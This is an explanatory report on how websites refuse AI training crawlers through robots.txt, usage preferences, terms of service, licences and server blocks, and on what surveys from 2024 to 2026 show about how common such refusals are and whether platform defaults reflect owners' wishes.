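# Shrinking Consent to AI Training on the Open Web

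## What is the web's knowledge commons, and how does a site refuse AI training?

The web's knowledge commons consists of the publicly readable web pages that many people write, maintain and reuse. Its best-known part is Wikipedia, where volunteers write and correct articles that anyone may copy under a free licence. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions about code, and the answers stay up for others with the same problem. OpenStax, a publisher at Rice University, puts complete college textbooks online for free.

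These pages are also good material for AI. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Site owners had long let programs copy their pages because they got something back. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes this as a bargain in which creators and publishers supplied content in return for acknowledgement and traffic from platforms. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who write for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and for Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the most widely used free licences, think generative AI has broken that bargain. Since 2023 a growing number of sites have refused to let AI developers train on their pages. How much a refusal achieves depends on which stage it applies to between web page and model.

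### From a page to a model

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and follows their links to find more. The large AI developers run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to collect training data. Many other model builders rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that maintains a free archive of over 300 billion web pages.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, works from a list of candidate addresses, which the software sorts by host and divides among a set of servers. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive is a sample of the web and generally holds a randomly selected subset of each site, so the tides article may appear in one month's crawl and be missing from the next. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that CCBot collected 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts in two weeks, including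 about 768 million pages at addresses new to it.

CCBot writes the article into an archive file, and Common Crawl puts the file on Amazon's storage service for anyone to download. A raw crawl makes poor training text because it is full of menus, spam and duplicate pages. To build a corpus (the body of text on which a model trains), people download one or more monthly snapshots and filter them. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examines C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open corpora made this way. Their builders used automatic filters to remove duplicate pages, low-quality text and personal details such as addresses. C4 comes from a single April 2019 snapshot and covers 15.9 million web domains, while Dolma draws on crawls from May 2020 to June 2023 and covers 45.2 million.

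Only the plain text of the tides article remains, and software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the predictions slightly better. The article has a tiny effect on a great many of those numbers.

Once a model has been trained on a page, nobody can find what it learned from that page and remove it. Nottingham and Krishnan (2026), in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, treat this as perhaps the most significant obstacle to any opt-out. The report summarises a September 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies held by the Internet Architecture Board, a technical oversight body. Participants noted that a model uses all its parameters for every task and cannot set aside the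 part that came from one source. A refusal therefore has to take effect earlier, when a crawler fetches the page or when someone filters the corpus.

### Five ways to refuse

A site can refuse in five ways, and many sites use several at once.

| Way to refuse | Who speaks | To whom | What happens if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The site's administrator | Crawlers, by name | The page loads as usual |
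| Usage preference | The site's administrator or the content's publisher | Anyone who might train on the content | Training goes ahead, usually unseen |
| Terms of service | The company or group that runs the site | Everyone who uses the site | The operator may have a legal claim |
| Licence condition | The copyright holder | Anyone who copies or adapts the work | The licence no longer covers the use, and the developer needs another legal ground |
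| Technical block | The server's operator, or a hosting company | Any request that fits a rule | The crawler gets an error, unless it disguises itself |

The oldest of these is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, as *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts. Search engines adopted it, and it worked as an informal standard for over twenty years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as a proposed standard. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that the rules "are not a form of access authorization," and warn that listing a private path in the file reveals its location to everyone. In a commons, many people write the pages but one administrator controls the file, a problem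 the workshop participants raised about social media. For example, someone who has answered questions on Stack Overflow for ten years cannot edit its robots.txt.

With a usage preference, a site can refuse a purpose, such as AI training, instead of naming each crawler it wants to block. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), an IETF draft, proposes a short line, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, which a server could send with each page or an administrator could add to robots.txt. This would take less upkeep than blocking crawlers by name. *AIPREF update* explains that an administrator who does that in robots.txt must identify many crawlers and understand what each one is for, while new ones appear all the time. The draft was still under revision in August 2026, and a simpler signal that several large AI companies plan to honour followed that October. A usage preference does not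 stop crawlers from fetching pages. It also does not change the law, and the companion draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), leaves copyright exceptions as they stand.

Terms of service set a site's rules for its users in ordinary legal language, so they allow finer distinctions than a list of crawlers. For example, a site can permit academic use but forbid anyone to build a competing service from its content. However, Longpre and colleagues note that most automatic crawlers ignore the terms, though the terms may give the operator grounds to sue.

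A licence covers the work itself, so it still applies if somebody republishes the tides article on another site, where the original site's robots.txt file has no effect. The most important licence term here is Creative Commons' noncommercial (NC) condition, which permits only uses not primarily aimed at commercial advantage or payment. Lawyers disagree about whether it rules out training. The workshop participants pointed out that a general-purpose model cannot apply "non-commercial only" to one source while it answers a question. A developer who wanted to comply would have to leave the page out of the training data or train a separate model for each combination of conditions.

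Only a technical block keeps crawlers out by itself. The server checks the name a program sends with its request, or the network address the request comes from, and returns an error instead of the page if either is on its blocklist. Names are easy to fake. Common Crawl warns on its *CCBot* page that other crawlers pass themselves off as its own, and it publishes its address ranges so that administrators can check whether a request is genuine. When one crawler gathers pages for both a search engine and AI training, a site that blocks it to avoid the training also loses the search traffic, which the workshop participants called "collateral damage".

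### A short robots.txt, line by line

Suppose the administrator of a free textbook site wants no part in training but still wants readers to find the books through search. This file would do it for three of the best-known names:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

Each `User-agent` line names a crawler, and the rules below apply to every crawler named in the group. GPTBot is named in the first group, so it is subject to `Disallow: /`. The slash matches the start of every path on the site, so GPTBot should fetch nothing except robots.txt itself. The same applies to CCBot. Googlebot, which gathers pages for Google Search, and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, are not named, so they follow the group marked with an asterisk, which allows them to crawl the whole site.

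Any training crawler that the administrator forgot to name also follows the asterisk group. ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, would then take the whole textbook. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists more than a dozen relevant names and warns that they change. It also notes that a robots.txt file covers only one host, so if the textbook's exercises are on a subdomain, the subdomain needs its own file.

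The third name in the file, Google-Extended, is a label in robots.txt rather than a separate crawler. Google fetches pages with its existing crawlers and uses the name only "in a control capacity", so Google-Extended never appears in a server log and a firewall cannot block it. In the example, Googlebot still collects the textbook for search, but the administrator uses the label to tell Google not to train future Gemini models on those pages. The administrator has to trust Google to comply, because activity on the textbook's server looks the same whether or not Google honours the label.

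### Training and retrieval

Retrieval means fetching a page to answer a user's question, without changing the model's parameters. If someone asks a chatbot when high tide is in Bristol, the software can look up a page, pass its text to the model for that one answer, and show a link. A site might reasonably want retrieval but refuse training, because the link can bring it readers.

OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training, while its OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. A site administrator can block GPTBot in robots.txt and still allow OAI-SearchBot. If the site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a user's request calls for it. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a person initiated them. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt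 for the same reason. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) advises blocking such visitors at the server.

Google separates training and retrieval differently. Google-Extended covers training and some retrieval, specifically of web pages that support the Gemini app's answers. It doesn't affect the AI summaries in Google Search, which have a separate control. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, that control doesn't affect training. An administrator who wants to opt out of both training and the Search summaries needs both settings.

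### Silence and consent

Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may fetch anything from a site if the site has no robots.txt file, or if the file has no group of rules for that crawler's name and no asterisk group. If a server error makes the file unreachable, the crawler must assume a complete refusal. Allowing access by default is sensible engineering, since the web would hardly have become searchable if every site had needed to opt in. But the default covers only fetching, so it is little evidence that a site agreed to a particular use of its content.

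Longpre and colleagues, who traced restrictions back to 2016, do not claim that sites without restrictions had consented. The workshop participants noted that an opt-out system permits the use of everything that carries no preference, including pages written before their authors had heard of language models. They also observed that copyright effectively starts from the opposite default, where the user has to ask. A robots.txt from 2015 that never mentions GPTBot is not evidence of consent, because GPTBot did not exist then. The same omission in 2026 is perhaps slightly better evidence, at least where an administrator has plainly thought about the file, but it may also mean that nobody has looked at the file for years.

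### Pages already collected

A new line in robots.txt takes effect quickly for future visits, because under the standard crawlers should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours. The line does not affect pages a crawler has already collected, for reasons that differ at each later stage of the pipeline.

Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's director, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that the format of its archive files prevents it from editing them after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl instead leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. The New York Times asked for removal in July 2023, and that November its spokesman said Common Crawl had complied. The Atlantic later found many Times articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive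 practices amid deletion claims*. Skrenta denies that Common Crawl lied to publishers, but he also says that a search showing "no captures" does not reflect what the archive stores. A publisher therefore cannot use the search tools to check whether its articles were removed. In June 2026, Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that American news publishers had gone further and demanded deletion of the archive.

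Deleting pages there would not remove them from the corpora that other people have already built. Longpre and colleagues report that C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma have each been downloaded between 100,000 and more than a million times, and C4 still reflects the web of April 2019, regardless of any later changes to its sources' robots.txt files. Common Crawl (2025) now publishes a registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives, so that people who use its data can see which owners have objected and decide whether to drop their pages.

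Opting out is even less effective against models that have already been trained. Developers build them over long periods and cannot easily update them when a site opts out, so the change affects the next model at the earliest, and only if its developers collect fresh data or filter the old. Opting out therefore does very little to protect an article on tides that has barely changed in years, but it does much more for a site whose value lies in what people will write next month, such as answers about a programming language released this year.

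## How much of the web refuses AI training crawlers?

Estimates range from less than 1% to more than half. Most of the spread comes from what researchers counted: sites or text, popular sites or all sites, one crawler or any crawler, robots.txt or the terms of service. The most thorough count is still the audit by Longpre and colleagues, which ends in April 2024. Later surveys measure different things, though some cover millions of sites.

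### The 2024 audit

Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 of the domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus, which gave them about 3,950 different "head domains". To represent the rest, they drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10.1 million that occur in all three corpora. Sites that occur in all three are probably a little better known than average, so this sample underrepresents the most obscure parts of the web.

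They then collected monthly copies of each site's home page, robots.txt file and terms of service from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of past web pages. The copies run from January 2016 to April 2024.

A site counted as fully restricted if its robots.txt barred the crawler of at least one of seven organisations from the whole site: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. This rule includes sites that bar only OpenAI's GPTBot, but excludes sites that close half their directories to every AI crawler.

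In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from fully restricted sites. By April 2024, the share was 5.0% in C4, 5.6% in Dolma and 6.6% in RefinedWeb. These estimates have margins of error of roughly two percentage points either way, because the researchers observed the head domains directly but inferred the rest from the random sample. Among the head domains, the fully restricted share of tokens rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the corpus.

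The jump in restrictions came directly after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended. Most of the newly closed sites already had moderate rules in robots.txt, such as a few off-limits directories. So the administrators who acted first were mostly people who already maintained the file.

### Sites, head domains and tokens

A small example shows how the same web can produce such different percentages. Suppose the web has only 1,000 sites. Ten large sites together hold 20% of all tokens, and 990 small sites hold the other 80%. Within each group, all sites are the same size. Three of the large sites and 30 of the small ones refuse AI crawlers.

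| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sites | (3 + 30) ÷ 1,000 | 3.3% |
| Share of the head | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| Share of all tokens | (3/10 × 20%) + (30/990 × 80%) | 8.4% |

A newspaper could accurately report any of the three figures. In the last row, the three large sites account for 6 of the 8.4 points and the 30 small sites for the other 2.4.

An audit by Longpre and colleagues found full restrictions on 3.4% of the random sites, 26.5% of the top 2,000 and 38.4% of the top 100, but on only 5 to 7% of all tokens. The share of random sites shows what site owners in general have decided, while the share of tokens shows how much text a developer would lose. The figures for the top sites matter to anyone who depends on a few big, well-maintained sources.

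*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines a dataset of captioned images for training models that handle both images and text. Of 11.6 million samples from the dataset's 50 largest domains, 5.4 million (47%) came from sites that bar GPTBot completely, but only 0.6% came from sites that bar every crawler. Because the count covers just 50 domains, one large site can change the result by many percentage points.

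### News sites refuse most

In the head sample, nearly 45% of the tokens from news sites were fully restricted by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. Forums and social media also contributed much of the rise in restrictions. News sites make up half of the top 2,000 domains but only about 5% of the random sample, where 71% are the websites of organisations or individuals. The 20 to 33% figure for the head therefore largely reflects restrictions by newspapers and magazines.

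The pattern had not changed much by the autumn of 2025. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) sorted the million most-visited sites in Google's Chrome traffic data by topic. Over 14% of news and politics sites barred GPTBot, as did a similar share of entertainment sites, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites. The gap between news and retail is wider among the largest companies. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports blocking rates of just under 60% for the top 500 news publishers and under 10% for the top retailers.

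Refusal rates also vary widely among news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 outlets to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades them on accuracy and political leaning. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% disallowed GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. The ratings come from a single source, but the gap is too wide for moderate errors in them to close. A developer who respects robots.txt therefore loses a much larger share of reliable news than of news in general.

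### Which crawlers sites name

Sites name the crawlers they block in robots.txt, so how well known a crawler is affects how many sites block it. In April 2024, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens in C4's head blocked OpenAI's crawlers. The share was 13.3% for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler, 4.9% for Cohere and 4.1% for Meta. Sites that blocked Google Search held only 1.0% of the tokens, so very few administrators wanted their sites left out of search.

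Longpre and colleagues think many administrators did not know about the smaller developers or could not keep their lists up to date. That is more likely than administrators trusting Cohere five times as much as OpenAI. Longpre told 404 Media for *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* that "other companies are flying under the radar."

Some administrators also disallowed crawler names to no effect. On 4.5% of the sites, robots.txt disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documents. Anthropic told the researchers that the other two names were not its own. The administrators of these sites presumably believed they had blocked Anthropic, but ClaudeBot still had permission to crawl them.

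The gap between crawlers has since narrowed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the top million sites in 2025, 10.6% barred GPTBot, 9.5% barred CCBot, 9.1% barred ClaudeBot and 8.9% barred Google-Extended. GPTBot was barred about 1.2 times as often as ClaudeBot, compared with nearly twice as often in the 2024 audit. Different samples may explain part of the change, since one study weighted sites by tokens and the other did not. But the gap would also be expected to narrow if administrators had switched from writing rules for one notorious crawler to pasting in whole lists.

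Many news publishers refuse AI training crawlers. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, tracks 63 crawlers across about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Half of the publishers block none of the crawlers, while a quarter block more than 20. Of all the publishers tracked, 38.1% block GPTBot and 37.5% block ClaudeBot.

### Terms of service give a much higher figure

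About 45% of C4's tokens, and slightly more than half of those in RefinedWeb and Dolma, came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling or AI use in April 2024. That is about eight times the robots.txt figure. It is not quite the share of the web that has refused AI, though people often quote it that way.

Many of these clauses forbid all automated crawling, and most are older than the dispute over AI. Longpre and colleagues report that restrictions on crawling in terms of service grew by 26 to 53% over the year to April 2024, so between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the restrictions in place at the end of that year already existed at its start. Terms that single out generative AI became common only in 2024.

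The estimate is also rough. An automatic system classified the terms, and for RefinedWeb the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 83%. The comparison between large and ordinary sites is more reliable. Restrictive terms appeared on 51.2% of the top 2,000 domains and 15.7% of the randomly sampled ones.

A site's terms and its robots.txt often disagree. Some sites forbid crawling in their terms but have no robots.txt file. Longpre and colleagues put this group at 35.1%, presumably of the few sites without a robots.txt, since almost every site in C4's head had one by then. Other sites have a restrictive robots.txt but no terms to back it up.

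A third group of sites allows noncommercial use in its terms, but robots.txt cannot express that condition. Administrators must either admit every crawler or block university researchers along with companies, and many block both. Anyone who reads only robots.txt would conclude that a site that blocks both refuses all use, though its terms permit research.

### What people ask chatbots for

The sites that refuse most do not supply the kind of text people most often ask chatbots to produce. Longpre and colleagues compared C4's head with WildChat, a set of one million conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT through a free public page. They sorted 100 conversations by hand to see what people wanted, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 1,000 more with the categories they had used for websites.

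News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens in C4's head, but fewer than 1% of the conversations were about news or current affairs. More than 30% asked for creative writing, such as stories, role-play or poems, which is scarce in the corpus. Sexual role-play made up 12% of the conversations, although fewer than 1% of the head domains had sensitive content, which the corpus builders had tried to filter out.

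This comparison is relevant to whether chatbots compete with publishers that refuse AI crawlers. If few people use a chatbot for news, a newspaper loses fewer readers to it. But the researchers warn against basing a copyright argument on the comparison, with good reason. The free page was hosted on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models, so its users were hardly typical. A model may also draw on news articles when it answers a general question, such as one about a country's economy, and the labels don't capture this. The conversations end in May 2024, so they are weak evidence of how people use chatbots now.

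### Counts since 2024

In August 2023, the month OpenAI documented its crawler GPTBot, almost 125,000 sites had a rule for it in their robots.txt files. By November, 578,000 did. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, traced this growth using data from the HTTP Archive, a project that records technical details of millions of sites each month.

The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), a yearly report built on the HTTP Archive, found GPTBot named in the robots.txt files of 4.5% of desktop sites in 2025, up from 2.9% the year before. The 2025 figure is an upper limit on the share of sites that block GPTBot by name, because a rule that names a crawler does not always block it. Vimeo, for example, blocks GPTBot from its site except for several sections, including its blog. According to figures from the network company Cloudflare that TechnologyChecker (2026) republished, 520 of 4,242 robots.txt files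 in September 2026 had a rule disallowing GPTBot somewhere, and 326 had one allowing it.

Several surveys of popular sites look at blocking. AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026) and a survey by Thunderbit (2026) both use the top 10,000 sites in Tranco, a ranking that researchers compile from several popularity measures. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 landing pages. Thunderbit and Zyte sell tools for collecting web data, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

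| Survey | Date | Denominator | What counts as refusal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Aug–Sept 2025 | Top 1,000 sites in Chrome data | Full block on GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Aug–Sept 2025 | Top 100,000 | Full block on GPTBot | 13.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Aug–Sept 2025 | Top million | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Thunderbit | May 2026 | 7,248 of Tranco's top 10,000 with a readable file | Block on any AI crawler | 20.3% |
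| Zyte | 2026 | 11,100 landing pages | Rule against an AI crawler by name | 12.7% |
| AnswerIndex | Nov 2026 | 6,368 of Tranco's top 10,000 with a readable file | Block on GPTBot | 16.8% |
| IPTC | 2026 | About 500 news publishers | Block on GPTBot | 38.1% |

The rows do not show a trend over time. For example, Thunderbit's 20.3% for May covers blocks on any AI crawler, while AnswerIndex's 16.8% for November covers blocks on GPTBot alone, so the drop does not mean that sites lifted their blocks.

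Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe their 10.6% as a share of the top million sites, but only 55.6% of those sites had a robots.txt file. If the 10.6% is instead a share of the sites with a file, the share of the full million is closer to 6%.

AnswerIndex corrected its figure because of a similar problem. It first reported that 25.2% of 7,083 sites blocked GPTBot. But 715 of those sites had returned an "unauthorised" or "forbidden" error instead of their robots.txt, and AnswerIndex had counted them as blocking every crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that gets such an error may treat the site as having no rules. On November 29 AnswerIndex removed the 715 sites and restated the figure as 16.8% of 6,368.

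Under either method, about 1,070 sites block GPTBot with a rule in robots.txt. That is 10.7% of the full 10,000, so the same survey can produce three different headline figures. The mistake also added the same 715 sites to every crawler's total, which hid most of the difference between training and search crawlers. After the correction, the figure for OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, fell from 16.2% to 6.7%.

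The corrected number is the right one for robots.txt, but it probably understates refusal overall, because a survey of robots.txt can't detect technical blocks. A server that returns "forbidden" to an unfamiliar program may well do the same to GPTBot.

Zyte reports that nearly four in ten sites effectively block AI crawlers, but that figure depends heavily on its definition of blocking. Only 12.7% of sites block AI crawlers by name, while another 27.2% have a rule against all crawlers, which also covers AI ones. This second group is surprisingly large, since sites without an AI-specific rule added only about 3 percentage points to the total in Thunderbit's survey. The samples differ, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the gap, so the four-in-ten figure is best left aside until someone else reproduces it.

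Counting newer opt-out files would not change the totals much. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues (2026), in *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, surveyed about 4 million domains and found that robots.txt was still the main way sites set permissions for crawlers. A newer file called ai.txt was starting to appear, especially on technology sites, and it rarely contradicted robots.txt on sites that had both.

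The larger gap in these surveys is their limited coverage of ordinary websites. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, points out in *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) that lists of top sites reveal little about "the small business sites, the parish councils, the personal blogs". Refusal appears to be much rarer there. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found opt-outs on between 0.70% and 3.82% of reachable sites in each of five national webs.

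### Did the 2024 forecast come true?

Longpre and colleagues also projected their trends a year ahead, using a standard statistical model based on past values and seasonal patterns. They expected that by April 2025 robots.txt would restrict a further 2 to 4% of all tokens in the three corpora and a further 7 to 11% of tokens in the head. They expected terms of service to restrict a further 6 to 10% of all tokens over the same period.

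No comparable measurement exists to check this against. The later surveys count sites, and an increase in the number of sites that refuse can't be converted into tokens without knowing which sites they are. In the example of 1,000 sites, one more refusal always adds a tenth of a point to the share of sites that refuse, but it removes 2% of all tokens if the site is large and 0.08% if it is small.

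The closest later figure comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of Common Crawl pages selected for educational quality. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, barred CCBot from those same pages. In April 2024, the figure for CCBot in C4's head was 13.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the FineWeb-Edu sample included only pages from the top million sites, and educational pages may be more or less restricted than others. A rise of 7 points would just fit the forecast for the head, but the comparison suggests little more than that refusal did not collapse after 2024.

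Growth may have slowed. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) examines 93 websites that AI answers or search results cite often and that block GPTBot today. Between 58% and 60% of them added the block within 120 days of the crawler's launch, and the other 40% or so added it over the nearly three years since. The steepest part of the rise therefore fell within the period that the forecasters used to fit their model, and a model fitted to a sudden jump can easily overestimate later growth.

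Between November 19 and 25, 2026, six of the 6,317 popular sites that AnswerIndex could compare began to block GPTBot, and three stopped. At that rate, the share of sites blocking it would grow by about 3 percentage points a year, but nine changes are far too few to make that estimate reliable.

Another team could run a proper test with the existing method, because Longpre and colleagues released their annotations. The team would fetch the current robots.txt files of the same 14,000 domains and weight them by the same token counts.

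## Do the signals say what site owners mean?

Many owners never wrote the opt-out on their own site. A small online shop usually runs on a hosted platform that writes its robots.txt, so one software release can opt thousands of shops out of AI training. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". Most counts of opt-outs don't distinguish these signals from decisions made by site owners. Owners who do write their own robots.txt have very few ways to express what they want in it.

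### Who wrote the opt-out?

Lawenda's study of five national webs found opt-outs on 0.70% of German sites and 3.82% of Czech ones, and traced each opt-out to its author. It started from every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in recent Common Crawl archives. In October 2026 the crawler reached 3,445,751 of these sites and collected their robots.txt files, home-page headers and tags, and a few rarer opt-out files. A site counted as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, carried a machine-readable refusal such as `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`, or refused in plain words in one of these files. A rule against all crawlers did not count, because it doesn't mention AI.

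The crawl found 45,837 opt-outs. To find out who had written them, Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with one another and with the templates that platforms and hosting companies use. An opt-out was a vendor default if the file matched a template that refuses training unless the owner changes it, and a vendor option if the owner had to switch the refusal on. Some files matched no template but were byte-for-byte identical on two or more sites, which suggests a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda classed the rest as individual files.

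Vendor defaults made up 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20% in the other three countries. In those three, individual files were the largest group, from 42% in Poland to 58% in Germany. These figures overstate how many owners wrote their own rules, because Lawenda labelled 43% of the individual files as software-generated.

The Czech and Slovak figures come mostly from one company, Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops. Its default setting allows search, disallows AI training and leaves AI answers unspecified. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, Lawenda found that the resulting line, `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. A survey in July would therefore have found far fewer Czech refusals than one in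 October, even if no shopkeeper had changed their mind.

Lawenda also estimated that platforms account for 90% of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany, and 84% of the gap between Slovakia and Germany. These are associations, and Lawenda chose the hypotheses only after a first look at the data. But the sudden change in the archived files makes it hard to believe that Czech owners simply care more about AI.

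### Defaults and options

Vendors' settings reach very different shares of their customers, depending on who has to act.

| Vendor | Setting | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | Refuses training unless the merchant changes it | 60.3 to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare | Managed robots.txt that the customer switches on | 0.32 to 2.09% |
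| Squarespace | Setting that the owner switches on | 0.19% |

Cloudflare's row covers only part of what the company does. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, so it can block a crawler before its requests reach the site. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether they want AI crawlers blocked this way. Such a block leaves no trace in robots.txt, so Lawenda's study could not detect it. Intermediaries therefore probably have more influence than the table shows.

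Terms of service added few opt-outs to the total. From a separate sample of 8,000 sites per country, Lawenda estimated that at most 0.092% of reachable sites had terms refusing text mining or AI training, so the typical Polish or German site has no such clause. The 2024 audit's much higher figure, about 45% of tokens, covered large sites and included general bans on crawling.

### Refusals missing from Common Crawl's lists

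Lawenda's lists of domains came from Common Crawl, whose crawler, CCBot, respects robots.txt. Sites that block CCBot rarely enter the archive, so a list of domains taken from the archive will miss many of them.

To measure the gap, Lawenda used a separate source, the Slovak registry's published list of all 493,505 registered .sk domains. Lawenda drew 10,000 of them at random, and 7,787 answered.

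| Slovak sites in the random sample | Opt-outs that name CCBot | Other opt-outs | All opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Common Crawl's list (2,010) | 0.35% | 2.59% | 2.94% |
| Not on the list (5,777) | 2.75% | 2.03% | 4.78% |
| Whole sample (7,787) | 2.13% | 2.17% | 4.30% |

The opt-out rate is 2.94% on the list and 4.30% in the random sample, so the list understates the rate by about a third. The difference comes entirely from sites that block CCBot. Other opt-outs are about equally common on and off the list.

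The list also overstates the role of platforms. Vendor defaults made up 71% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list but 30% in the random sample, where individual files made up 47%. Shops using Shoptet's default stay on the list because it doesn't block CCBot. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt does block it, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used that file were missing from the list. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but the size of the error is unknown because the other four registries don't publish their domains.

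This bias should barely affect the random sample in the 2024 audit. Every domain in that sample also occurs in C4, which dates from April 2019, before anyone had a reason to block AI crawlers. The bias would affect a repeat of the audit that used a new corpus.

### Is a default the owner's choice?

EU law assumes that each rightholder decides whether to opt out, and it is unsettled whether a platform's default counts as that decision. The table above gives good reason to doubt that it does, because a setting reaches 95% of shops when it is on by default and 2% when owners have to find it. The opt-out rate therefore mostly reflects the vendor's choice. Some shopkeepers would probably choose differently if asked. For example, a garden tool seller may want chatbots to know about its products. Shopkeepers also may not hold the rights to the product photos and descriptions on their sites.

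Still, owners can change the default, and people leave many technical settings to vendors they pay. Leaving the decision entirely to owners doesn't reveal their wishes either. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* argues that few people know about or understand the robots.txt opt-out, and that those who hear of it put it off because they have more urgent things to do. On that view, 2% uptake reflects awareness and spare time more than willingness to supply training data.

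Sites can also be open to AI crawlers by default, without any decision by their owners, if the platform writes nothing about AI into its customers' files. A developer who ignores Shoptet's default opt-out because the shopkeeper didn't choose it should be equally reluctant to treat the lack of an opt-out on another platform as permission. This seems to be the strongest argument for respecting defaults, though it doesn't show that owners agree with them.

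More than a third of the Czech shops in the Shoptet data had no `Content-Signal` line, and the study does not establish why. If their owners cleared the setting, then many shopkeepers look at it, and those who left it alone may well have meant to. If Shoptet never applied the setting to those shops, the figure is not evidence of what anyone wanted. Lawenda proposes surveying owners on hosted platforms, which would be a more direct way to find out what they meant.

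Lawenda describes three designs a platform could use. A default with a clear notice protects the most sites. A question during sign-up, like Cloudflare's, gives better evidence that the owner made a choice. Having no default gives the owner full control, but most owners never use it.

### What robots.txt cannot express

Suppose the administrator of the free textbook site writes the robots.txt file personally and knows exactly which uses to allow: universities may train on the books but companies may not, search engines may list them, and chatbots may quote them if they link back. The administrator can express almost none of this in robots.txt, which only specifies which paths named crawlers may fetch.

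Site owners cannot specify a purpose in robots.txt, so the file does not stop the operator of a permitted crawler from finding a new use for the pages. They also cannot state conditions such as noncommercial use, credit or payment, which causes many of the contradictions that the 2024 audit found between robots.txt and terms of service.

Inferring what owners want from the crawlers they block is therefore risky. In Germany, Hungary and Poland, between 45% and 75% of the opt-outs that Lawenda found applied only to training. The others also blocked AI search or assistants. Some of those owners surely wanted that, but others may have pasted in a long list without checking what each crawler does. Between 20% and 42% of the sites that opted out by naming crawlers listed only one company's crawlers. Few of those owners can have meant to refuse only OpenAI.

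### Crawlers that serve several purposes

Blocking crawlers by name works best when each one serves a single purpose. Googlebot collects pages for Google's search results, the AI summaries above them and Gemini's training, so very few owners can block it without losing search traffic they need.

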